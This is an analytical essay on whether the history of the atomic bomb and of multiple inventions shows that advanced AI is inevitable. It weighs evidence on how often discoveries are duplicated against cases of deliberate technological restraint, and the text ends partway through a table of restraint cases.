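# Do nuclear weapons and other dangerous inventions show that advanced AI is inevitable?

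## What is claimed to be inevitable, and which episodes are cited

During the Second World War the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all worked on an atomic bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that scientists in these countries knew in advance that the weapon might have enormous consequences and tried to build it anyway. Many people who write about artificial intelligence conclude from this that when a technology is both dangerous and useful, several parties will pursue it at once, nobody can stop all of them, and so somebody will build it. Advanced AI, meaning systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work, looks both dangerous and useful, so by this argument nobody can stop it either.

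The inevitability thesis is the claim that somebody will build a technology whatever the people involved decide. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) base it partly on nuclear weapons, which they treat as the "true test" of whether humanity can control technology. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the answer. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, a blog essay on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, expresses the same idea about weapons: "any war-making device that can be built will be built".

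The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has also spread well beyond people who hold the thesis. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* traces it through government speeches, policy debate and the press. In 2024, a body that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme for advanced AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the bomb. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". These are calls to win a race, which people can make without thinking the race was inevitable.

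Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because new technologies follow the money and regulation changes where the money is. Ord thinks the bomb offers useful hints about later technologies, but he warns that such projects depend heavily on chance and might not turn out the same way twice.

### Three forms of the thesis

People who call a technology inevitable can mean quite different things by it, and the differences matter for what evidence they need.

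The weakest claim is that somebody will eventually build the technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is an example. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological efforts continue. Someone could accept the conjecture and still think that governments can delay a particular technology for a century.

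A stronger claim is that the technology would have arrived on schedule anyway, because if its actual makers had not built it, others would have done so within a few years. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies many current AI systems, appealed to this claim in May 2023 when he spoke of regretting his life's work. Fortune (2023) quotes him as consoling himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Nobody can check the claim directly because it is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some event or decision had been different. The usual evidence for it is multiple discovery, in which two or more parties independently make the same discovery or invention.

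The strongest form of the claim, arrival despite prevention, is that somebody will build the technology even if the main parties try to stop it. Anyone who tells a government that a ban or treaty would be pointless is relying on this form or something close to it.

All of these claims appear in one paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He writes that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", which is a claim of eventual arrival. He adds that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast (arrival on schedule), and that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" (arrival despite prevention). This last claim doesn't depend on the transistor.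 Amodei bases it on the economic and military value of AI and the lack of any way to enforce a halt, which are political conditions that could change.

Amodei's own view of the politics changed, at least in part. In January he called even a substantial slowing untenable and allowed only for a slight moderation. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he added that pacing does not mean halting. That position is compatible with believing that advanced AI will eventually arrive, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that nobody has any say over the timing.

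Evidence that an invention would eventually have arrived does not show that it would have arrived despite efforts to prevent it. The telephone, a harmless invention, is an example. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone. Barnett and colleagues note that Bell's was the fifth filing recorded that day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. This is good evidence that somebody was going to build a telephone, and decent evidence that Gray would have had one soon if Bell had lost interest. But no coalition of governments was trying to stop the telephone, so the filings don't show what would have happened if one had tried.

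If eventual arrival is true but the stronger claims are not, governments may still be able to delay a technology for decades. If arrival on schedule is true, one company or country that abstains delays the technology by a few years at most, although an agreement among everyone able to build it might delay it much longer. Such an agreement is futile only if arrival despite prevention is true.

### Which episodes count

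An episode must meet four conditions to support the argument from the bomb. One is that at least two parties pursued the technology at roughly the same time, because if only one did, we can't tell whether anyone else would have.

The efforts must also have been independent. They are more independent the less they shared publications, staff, stolen information or proof that the invention works. Ord counts the single bit of information that atomic weapons were feasible among the most important secrets of the war, because governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might never work. A clearer failure of independence is the case of Britain, which acquired long-range missiles in 1968 by buying them from the United States.

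Next, the developers or their governments must have recognised the danger before they finished the technology, because nobody can decline to build something over a danger they have not noticed. In the case of the bomb, this happened unusually early. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw the military use of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea quiet for that reason.

Finally, the parties must have known of the danger and pursued the technology anyway. This condition doesn't require that anyone tried to prevent the technology and failed. So an episode can meet all four conditions and still be poor evidence that technologies arrive despite efforts to prevent them.

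The fourth condition admits only technologies that people went on to pursue, so even a long list of qualifying episodes cannot show how often people in a similar position held back. Drawing a rule from the list alone would be selection bias, which here means generalising from cases that people remember because they fit.

### The physics, and where the money went

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus by a neutron. Each split releases a tiny amount of energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. A bomb needs this chain reaction to be very fast. According to Ord, going from splitting one nucleus to splitting a useful share of the material requires scaling up by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

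The scarce ingredient in a nuclear weapon is fissile material, here meaning uranium-235 or plutonium. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are isotopes, forms of the same element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Because they are chemically identical, separating them was a huge industrial undertaking. Plutonium comes from nuclear reactors, and nobody had built one in 1939.

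No country can make a nuclear weapon without one of these materials, according to a report by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, summarised in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2007). Nuclear Monitor (2008), covering the panel's next report, described producing them as the most difficult step in making a weapon.

American spending fits that description. By Ord's figures, the US programme cost $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Oak Ridge, which separated uranium, received 60% of the Manhattan Project's money; Hanford, which produced plutonium, received 20%; and Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, received 4%. Ord puts all the scientific work at 8%, but says this understates its difficulty, because first-rate scientists were scarce and money could not quickly produce more of them.

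Few people foresaw how much the atomic bomb would cost. In July 1941 the MAUD report, which summarised what the British programme knew, estimated that a plant able to supply ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. At its peak in June 1944 the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, close to one in every thousand Americans. The United States was already at war and could afford the project, which in total cost about as much as nine days of American war spending.

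A hydrogen bomb gets energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. It needs an atomic (fission) bomb to set it off, so a country has to learn to build one first.

### Dates and parties

The scientific and wartime dates below, and those of each country's first weapons, come from Ord. The dates of the early attempts at international control come from Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*.

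- 1933: Szilard, then in Britain, conceived the neutron chain reaction. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently a year later.
- December 1938: The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium and published almost immediately.
- January to April 1939: Once the news was out, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. Szilard asked for silence, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published. On 29 April German officials met in secret to discuss fission, and a project in the war office followed.
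- August 1939: A letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt.
- July 1941: The British completed the MAUD report.
- September 1942: The United States put General Leslie Groves in charge and began spending on a very large scale.
- August 1945: The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima (6 August) and Nagasaki (9 August). In Hiroshima alone about 140,000 people had died within five months.
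- 1946: The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, largely Oppenheimer's work, set out a scheme to head off an arms race. A revised version, the Baruch plan, went to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it.
- 1949: The Soviet Union had a fission bomb.
- 1952: Britain had a fission bomb and the United States a hydrogen bomb.
- 1953: The Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some fusion. Its first "true" hydrogen bomb followed in 1955.
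- 1957: Britain had a hydrogen bomb. Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- 1960: France had a fission bomb.
- 1964: China had a fission bomb, and three years later a hydrogen bomb.
- 1968: France had a hydrogen bomb. In July governments began signing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970.

People who cite the bomb often cite other weapons too. The table lists the main ones and the countries involved, whether or not those countries worked independently.

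| Episode | Main parties | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | United States, Britain, Germany, Soviet Union and Japan during the war; France and China afterwards | Programmes from 1939; first weapons 1945 to 1964 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, China, France | First weapons 1952 to 1968 |
| Long-range missiles | United States, Soviet Union, Britain (by purchase), China, France | 1959 to 1985 |
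| Chemical weapons | Germany, France, Britain and other powers in the First World War; many states later | Large-scale use from 1915 |
| Biological weapons | Japan, Britain, United States, Soviet Union, among others | State programmes mainly from the interwar years on |

The missile dates depend on what counts as having a missile. Ord gives 1959 for the United States and 1960 for the Soviet Union, which seem to be the years their missiles were ready for use. The Soviet Union had already tested an intercontinental missile in flight in August 1957, so counting from test flights puts it first.

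## The case that such inventions come whatever anyone decides

The idea that inventions arrive regardless of their inventors is older than the atomic bomb. In 1922 two sociologists at Columbia University, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. *Simultaneous Invention*, a post by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, repeats some of the best known: Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at evolution, and Joseph Priestley found oxygen in 1774, a year after Carl Wilhelm Scheele. Ogburn and Thomas also counted at least six men who claimed to be the first to run a railway on electricity, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

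If Gray had a telephone on the same day as Bell, the world didn't need Bell to invent it. A long enough list of such cases suggests that inventions depend on how much people already know, and rarely on any particular inventor.

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton, who had collected about 260 duplicated discoveries, went further and argued that duplication is the normal pattern. He called discoveries that only one person makes "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. His explanation was that most duplicates are never recorded as such. Scientists who learn that someone else is ahead of them often drop the problem, as the mathematician Jacques Hadamard recorded doing. Others never publish, or work in secret. Anyone who reaches the result after it is published is recorded as confirming it, even if they found it independently.

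Some of this must be right, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because its supporters can count duplicated discoveries as evidence and treat discoveries with only one known author as duplicates that nobody noticed.

Kelly (2009), in *Progression of the Inevitable*, gives the fullest version of the argument. He accepts that only running history twice could prove it, but offers three kinds of evidence. First, some measured trends, such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), hold steady whatever people do to shift them. Second, continents that had little or no contact in ancient times developed technologies in much the same order. Third, most inventions have several independent inventors. Historians have listed 23 people who made incandescent bulbs before Edison, and six wartime teams separately worked out the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction.

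Kelly doesn't think everything about an invention is inevitable. In his view, the electric light bulb was bound to come, but not necessarily with a filament of carbonised bamboo. He adds that such details often matter more to people than the inevitable part. This is a large concession in the case of weapons, because the details include who gets the weapon first and what they do with it.

To look for a statistical law behind the lists, the psychologist Dean Simonton pooled several of them, 1,546 cases by Kelly's count, and compared how many discoveries had two discoverers with how many had three, four, five or six. The numbers roughly followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when a rare event has many separate chances of happening. In that distribution, if the average number of discoverers is m, the share of discoveries with exactly k of them is m^k × e^(−m) / k!. Kelly reads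 the fit as a sign that luck largely decides who finds what, so that one finder could replace another.

However, the formula also gives a value for k = 0, the share of possible discoveries that no one makes. With an average of one discoverer for each possible discovery, 26% of possible discoveries would have two or more discoverers, 37% would have one, and 37% would have none. The lists can't show that last group because they include only discoveries that someone made. If Simonton's model is right, people missed many discoveries that they could have made in a given period.

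The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the thesis, the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), sets no date and covers only "important basic capabilities". Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, explains that the conjecture needs this limit because there are so many possible machines that nobody will ever build even all the fairly simple ones. He also shows how long an invention can take to be built. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by rotating airscrew, and helicopters followed some centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

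### From the telephone to full automation

In their October 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues apply these ideas to AI. They start with a choice that companies like theirs seem to face, between building AI agents that take over whole jobs and building AI tools that help people do them. They call this a false choice, arguing that agents will be so much more useful that somebody is bound to build them. Some steps in this argument have much better support than others.

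The case starts from the fact that inventions have prerequisites. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or electric light before learning to generate electricity, so inventions come in an order that nobody chose. The essay adds that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran their jet engines a month apart in 1937. The essay estimates from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

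The other evidence for a fixed order comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their ancestors and his had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigated farming, currency, the number zero and standing armies.

Prerequisites limit what people can invent at a given time, but having them doesn't mean that anyone will go ahead. Babbage never finished his machine, though Sandberg notes that workshops of the day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. Sandberg also doubts that the order of inventions is so fixed. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come before, they would have spared the New World its worst epidemics. When Cortés met the Aztecs, the two societies had come up with many of the same things, but at different times, and it was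 the Spanish who crossed the ocean. That is good evidence that inventions arrive eventually, but poor evidence that they follow any schedule.

Americans came close to giving up nuclear power, but Barnett and colleagues think this is weak evidence that people can control technology, because coal, oil, gas and dams could supply the electricity instead. They think a technology that does something nothing else can do is a better test, so they choose nuclear weapons, which are orders of magnitude more powerful than the alternatives and which many countries built despite international efforts to limit their spread. They accept human cloning as a counterexample, but say it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that prevention fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains.

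They then argue that AI fits the rule, because machines could in principle do any task, so a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind. They also expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without a cleaner. The essay ends by welcoming these changes and advertising jobs for software engineers.

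In this form, the thesis is much harder to dismiss than the claim that whatever can be built will be built. It predicts that people will give up technologies that have substitutes or whose benefits come slowly, so a list of abandoned technologies doesn't refute it. But that leaves few cases to test it on. Somebody also has to judge whether an advantage was overwhelming, and their judgement is unreliable if they already know whether the technology was built.

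A bigger problem is that the essay's examples of failed control all involve technologies that already existed. Besides nuclear weapons, it cites Catholic monarchies that tried to restrain the printing press, Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. In those three cases, governments were trying to stop a technology from spreading. International efforts to limit nuclear weapons also began after the United States had used two. None of the four is a case where the main parties tried to prevent a technology from being developed at all and failed. So the essay has some evidence that secrets leak and that latecomers catch up, but hardly any that a technology arrives despite efforts to prevent it.

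The essay also concedes that delay may be possible, though not giving up the technology entirely. This concession matters for decisions about AI now, because a government that could delay a dangerous technology by thirty years might think the effort worthwhile even if it expected the technology to be built eventually.

Amodei thinks powerful AI is inevitable, mainly because the recipe is so simple that such systems almost "emerge spontaneously" once someone has enough data and computing power. He traces the inevitability back to the transistor, "or arguably even earlier when we first learned to control fire". An inevitability that old doesn't determine when powerful AI will arrive, and Amodei does think people have some choice over the timing. He wants democracies to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from autocracies, which he thinks would slow them by a few years, and to use the lead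 to build AI more carefully.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Amodei's line that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". But Amodei goes on to say in the essay that whether people survive the test depends on "our character and our determination as a species".

### How often two people make the same discovery

Kelly, like Barnett and colleagues, relies on duplication being common. Even a long list of duplicated discoveries can't establish that, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Calculating a rate requires counting both. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews the attempts to do this, and the rates are surprisingly low.

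In spring 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether anyone had ever published their result before they did. By Clancy's account, 63% said this had happened at least once. Kelly, who gives slightly different figures for the same survey, treats such answers as the strongest evidence that duplication is everywhere. Yet only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project when they answer, the risk over a whole project is about twice that, or 2.5%.

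These numbers are compatible. A scientist who takes on 40 projects in a career, each with a 2.5% chance that someone else gets there first, has a 64% chance of being beaten on at least one. So most scientists are beaten to a discovery at some point, even though it rarely happens with any given discovery.

The cleanest data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams normally send a finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until they publish. The archive therefore includes work by teams who finished and then found that someone had beaten them. This partly answers Merton's point about hidden duplicates, though the archive misses teams who heard of a rival and gave up early. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein searched it for separate teams working on the same or closely related proteins between 1999 and 2017,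 and found them for 2.9% of proteins.

Two other studies are harder to interpret. Painter and colleagues looked for new technical terms in papers on evolutionary medicine and found that 5.6% of the terms that lasted had appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery is nearer 2 or 3%, because some of those papers share an author. Bikard identified 10,927 pairs of matching papers in a database of 29.3 million, which would be less than 0.1%, but his method only detects pairs that other papers often cite together.

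Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had filed first. When two people applied for essentially the same invention, the patent office decided between them in a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the matching years. Even if every decision concerned a true duplicate, the rate of duplication is about 0.02%.

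Clancy then asks how long the world would wait if the one person working on an idea dropped it. Suppose there is a constant chance p each year that somebody else publishes it. The chance that nobody has published it after n years is then (1 − p)^n. After 20 years, that is 67% if p is 2% and 54% if p is 3%, so it's more likely than not that nobody else publishes the idea within two decades. Clancy thinks these figures may overstate the chance of rediscovery, because they assume that a project takes only a year. If a project takes two years and the same 2 to 3% chance applies to each two-year period, the chance that nobody publishes within 20 years rises to between 74 and 82%.

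The assumption that p stays constant is doubtful. An idea may become easier to find as knowledge around it fills in, or harder as researchers move on to other things. The data on later rediscovery don't settle whether p changes. Clancy estimates that people reinvent at most 8% of patented inventions over the following decade, based on the share of American patents that examiners cited when rejecting later applications. But those data leave out would-be inventors who search the records, find the patent and give up.

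The First World War is one of the nearest things we have to running history twice, because scientists on each side couldn't easily read the other side's work. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. Judging by the titles of their papers, scientists on the two sides also worked on increasingly different things in each year of the war. If inventions simply arrived when their time came, we would expect the two sides to keep making the same discoveries in parallel.

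Mathematics in the Cold War is a longer example. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said that one problem had stumped him for 20 years, and that nobody he asked in America could help. When the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. Still, the Soviet results had no obvious large effect on the quality of American mathematics. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may already have reached America, or that Americans may have found them independently.

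### Important ideas attract more people

A defender of the inevitability thesis can reasonably reply that it is about inventions like the telephone and the atomic bomb, not the average paper. More people look for an answer when it is obviously valuable, so duplicates should be more common among such inventions.

The protein data support this. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting work. They found that the more promising proteins drew many more teams. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Papers on proteins that more than one team solved received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the others.

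Clancy suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that the yearly chance of someone publishing an important idea might be 10% instead of 2 or 3%. The chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years would then fall to 12%. He concludes that the main lines of science and technology are fairly secure against the loss of any one person, but the minor branches are not. The ideas most at risk are those whose importance people see only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

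Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) tests this on about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For each, Potter checked whether anyone else had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, made a serious attempt to build one, or succeeded or come close. Someone else had done at least one of these for 105 inventions (55%), and had succeeded or come close for 72 (38%). Seven people in four countries invented stainless steel without knowing of one another. The rates varied little between types of invention and did not clearly change over the period.

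Potter tried to leave out people who were only copying. Thomas Hancock, for instance, seems to have begun work on vulcanised rubber after taking apart a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But independence is hard to establish from old records, and Potter mostly accepted historians' judgement that two efforts were independent, so his figure could be too high. It could also be too low, because people who stopped when they heard that a rival had succeeded may have left no record.

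Potter's percentages are far above Clancy's, but they measure different things. Clancy's sources mostly count people who did the same work at about the same time. Potter's broadest category includes Julius Lilienfeld, who filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed for theirs, but almost certainly could not have made one that worked. Potter's 38% figure is therefore the most relevant to whether an invention would have arrived on schedule. It means that he found no second success or near-success for about three in five inventions, even among those that changed the world.

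Li, Lin and Wu tried to do the same for scientific breakthroughs on a much larger scale. Their *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) relies on a number called the disruption index, which is meant to detect papers that replace the work they build on. For any paper it is

D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk),

where Ni is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nj the number that cite both, and Nk the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later scientists cite the new paper and ignore what came before it.

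Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and grouped them by their most-cited reference. They reason that two papers that replace the same predecessor report equivalent discoveries. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results. Some predecessors had far more successors than a Poisson distribution would predict. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions, although funding and institutions shape how and when they come.

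This is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper reports how the groups vary in size, but not what share of all breakthroughs had a duplicate. Its other main example is the structure of DNA, which it credits to Watson and Crick and, independently, to Franklin and Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen X-ray results from Franklin's laboratory.

The index is also in dispute. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, criticise a different paper, on ageing scientists, that uses the same measure. When they ranked countries using that paper's data, Iraq and Nigeria were the most disruptive in the world, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers, against 26.9% for China. They think the index picks up local citation habits. They also point out that a paper with only three relevant citations can get a high score. Li and colleagues avoid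 that last problem by requiring 100 citations, but they still face the more basic objection that a change in what people cite needn't mean a change in ideas. This objection is serious for them because they use citations to decide whether two discoveries are the same.

The protein data and Potter's count are therefore the main evidence that important ideas are often duplicated. Fission and AI both seem to be on the favourable side of Clancy's distinction, since people saw that they would matter long before anyone had finished the work.

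### One inventor fewer, or none

Even a high rate of duplication doesn't guarantee that an invention arrives on schedule. The table uses Clancy's formula to show the chance that nobody else has succeeded after 5 years and after 20 years.

| Chance each year that someone else succeeds | Nobody within 5 years | Nobody within 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% |
| 3% | 86% | 54% |
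| 10% | 59% | 12% |
| 37% | 10% | under 0.1% |

An idea with a 10% chance of being found each year will probably turn up within a generation, but there is a 59% chance that it won't have turned up after five years. For a 90% chance that someone else succeeds within five years, the yearly chance has to be about 37%. Someone who says "if we don't build it, others will, and soon" is claiming a yearly chance of roughly that size. The claim may well be true when several well-funded teams are close to the same goal, but the average rates for science are far lower.

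Duplication rates are at least the right kind of evidence for that claim, which is about what happens when one party drops out and the others carry on. Suppose, for illustration, that ten teams each have an independent 5% chance of success every year. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If one team quits, that chance falls to 37% and the average wait grows from about 2.5 years to 2.7, so quitting delays the invention very little.

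Now suppose that all ten teams stop because their governments have agreed on a ban, but one hidden team elsewhere carries on with a 1% chance of success each year. The chance that it succeeds within 20 years is then 18%. With a 30% chance each year, it would almost certainly succeed in that time. Whether the ban would prevent the invention therefore depends on the hidden team's yearly chance. We can't estimate that chance from the history of telephones and proteins, because nobody was trying to stop the people who worked on them.

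Whether an invention comes whatever anyone decides probably depends a good deal on how much the work costs and how easy it is to hide. Most of the duplicate inventions in these studies were within the means of a workshop or a university laboratory, whereas the atomic bomb took a huge industrial programme. Kelly cites six wartime teams as having worked out the same formula, but only one of them went on to make a bomb.

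## The case that choices decided the outcome

People who reject the inevitability thesis begin by questioning its examples. The telephone, the jet engine and the atomic bomb were all built. Dangerous machines that people planned and then dropped rarely make it into the history books, so anyone who reasons from famous cases will tend to conclude that dangerous machines always get built. Suppose that ten technologies once looked feasible, valuable and dangerous, and that people built four and dropped six. Because of this selection bias, someone who had heard only of the four would think that all such technologies get built, when the actual rate was 40 percent.

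| Technology | What happened | Still well known? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A government built it and used it in a war | Yes |
| B | Two rivals built it at the same time | Yes |
| C | One country built it and many others copied it | Yes |
| D | Several countries built it and later banned it | Yes |
| E | A company built it after a thirty-year delay | No |
| F | Its developers dropped it because of the danger | Yes |
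| G | Its developers dropped it because of the danger | No |
| H | A new government cancelled it | No |
| I | It cost too much | No |
| J | It turned out not to work | No |

Someone who knows only the five famous technologies will think that 80% of such technologies get built. Across all ten, the figure is 50%, or 40% without the one that arrived thirty years late. Including the forgotten cases therefore makes the inevitability thesis look much weaker. But danger stopped only two of the ten, so these cases don't show that people usually turn down a technology because it is dangerous.

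### Maas's list of unbuilt technologies

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected some forgotten cases of technological restraint, meaning decisions to delay, abandon or never begin a technology that looked feasible and useful. The United States held back from nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences because of the risks and its treaty commitments. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Maas estimates that states began or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

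He suspects that even a long list of cases of restraint is incomplete. Some decisions left no public record, and people don't notice that a technology is missing if they have never heard of it. Historians may also misread a decision to hold back because they assume that the technology could never have worked and that its sponsors would have raced to build it if they had seen a chance. This is plausible but, like Merton's argument about hidden duplicates, hard to test, because someone who believes in restraint can attribute any missing technology to an unrecorded choice.

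Maas's list also has a selection bias, because he looked for technologies that people had delayed or dropped. His examples are enough to refute the claim that people always build what they can. To learn how often people hold back, we would need a list of tempting technologies compiled by someone who didn't know which ones had been built.

The reasons for restraint are often disputed too. Maas writes that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and liked the idea of touring. A reader of the essay found this deeply implausible and blamed the batteries, whose average energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that culture and engineering are hard to separate here, because electric cars seemed feminine partly because of their shorter journeys and lack of a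 hand crank. But that supports much of the battery explanation, since the batteries were the reason the journeys were short. In any case, nobody gave up electric cars because they were dangerous, so the example is of little use in judging what people do about dangerous technologies.

### Temptations that somebody resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. This rules out technologies that people dropped because they were too expensive or didn't work. Jeffrey Heninger has studied three cases for the project, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them.

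One example is geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Nobody has done it, and climate scientists and campaigners have effectively prevented the research. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition is one reason the evidence is missing. The restraint depended on rather few people. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing the idea, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

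Nuclear power is another example. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from such decisions at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Until around 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a steady fraction. Opposition and regulation then led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply and safely. A decision not to use a technology can therefore hold back its development for decades.

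The last is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that the world lost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives as a result. It attributes this to the incentives of the ethics boards that approve medical research, which take the blame if they allow a trial that goes badly but get little credit for one that goes well.

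It isn't clear that anyone who could have acted would have received these enormous sums. Pfizer would not have sold many more vaccines by finishing two months earlier, and much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air for everybody. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The cases do show that social norms backed by enforceable rules can hold back a technology even when the world would gain trillions from it, but they are much weaker evidence that a company or government will forgo gains it could keep for itself. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

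### Four questions about six cases

How much a case counts against the inevitability thesis depends partly on whether the technology was feasible, whether it was valuable to the party that refrained, whether that party recognised the danger, and whether the danger caused the restraint. A case that clearly met all four conditions would be strong evidence that people can turn down something they want because it is dangerous. None of these six cases quite meets all four conditions permanently.

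| Case | Feasible? | Valuable to the party that refrained? | Danger recognised? | Did danger cause the restraint? | Form of the thesis it damages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiological weapons | Probably | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear | Arrival on schedule, weakly |
| Teller's 10-gigaton bomb | Unknown | Hardly | Yes | Unclear | None of the three |
| Recombinant DNA after Asilomar | Yes | Very | Yes, though uncertain | Yes | Arrival on schedule, but only briefly |
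| Human cloning | Probably | Little | Yes | Partly | Arrival on schedule |
| Nuclear proliferation | Yes, for many states | Often | Yes | Partly | Arrival despite prevention |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Not yet | Little so far | Yes, though disputed | Apparently | None yet |

Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material to poison an area. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned them, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. All three countries had nuclear weapons, so they weren't giving up much, which makes their restraint less impressive. Maas does not say why they abandoned radiological weapons.

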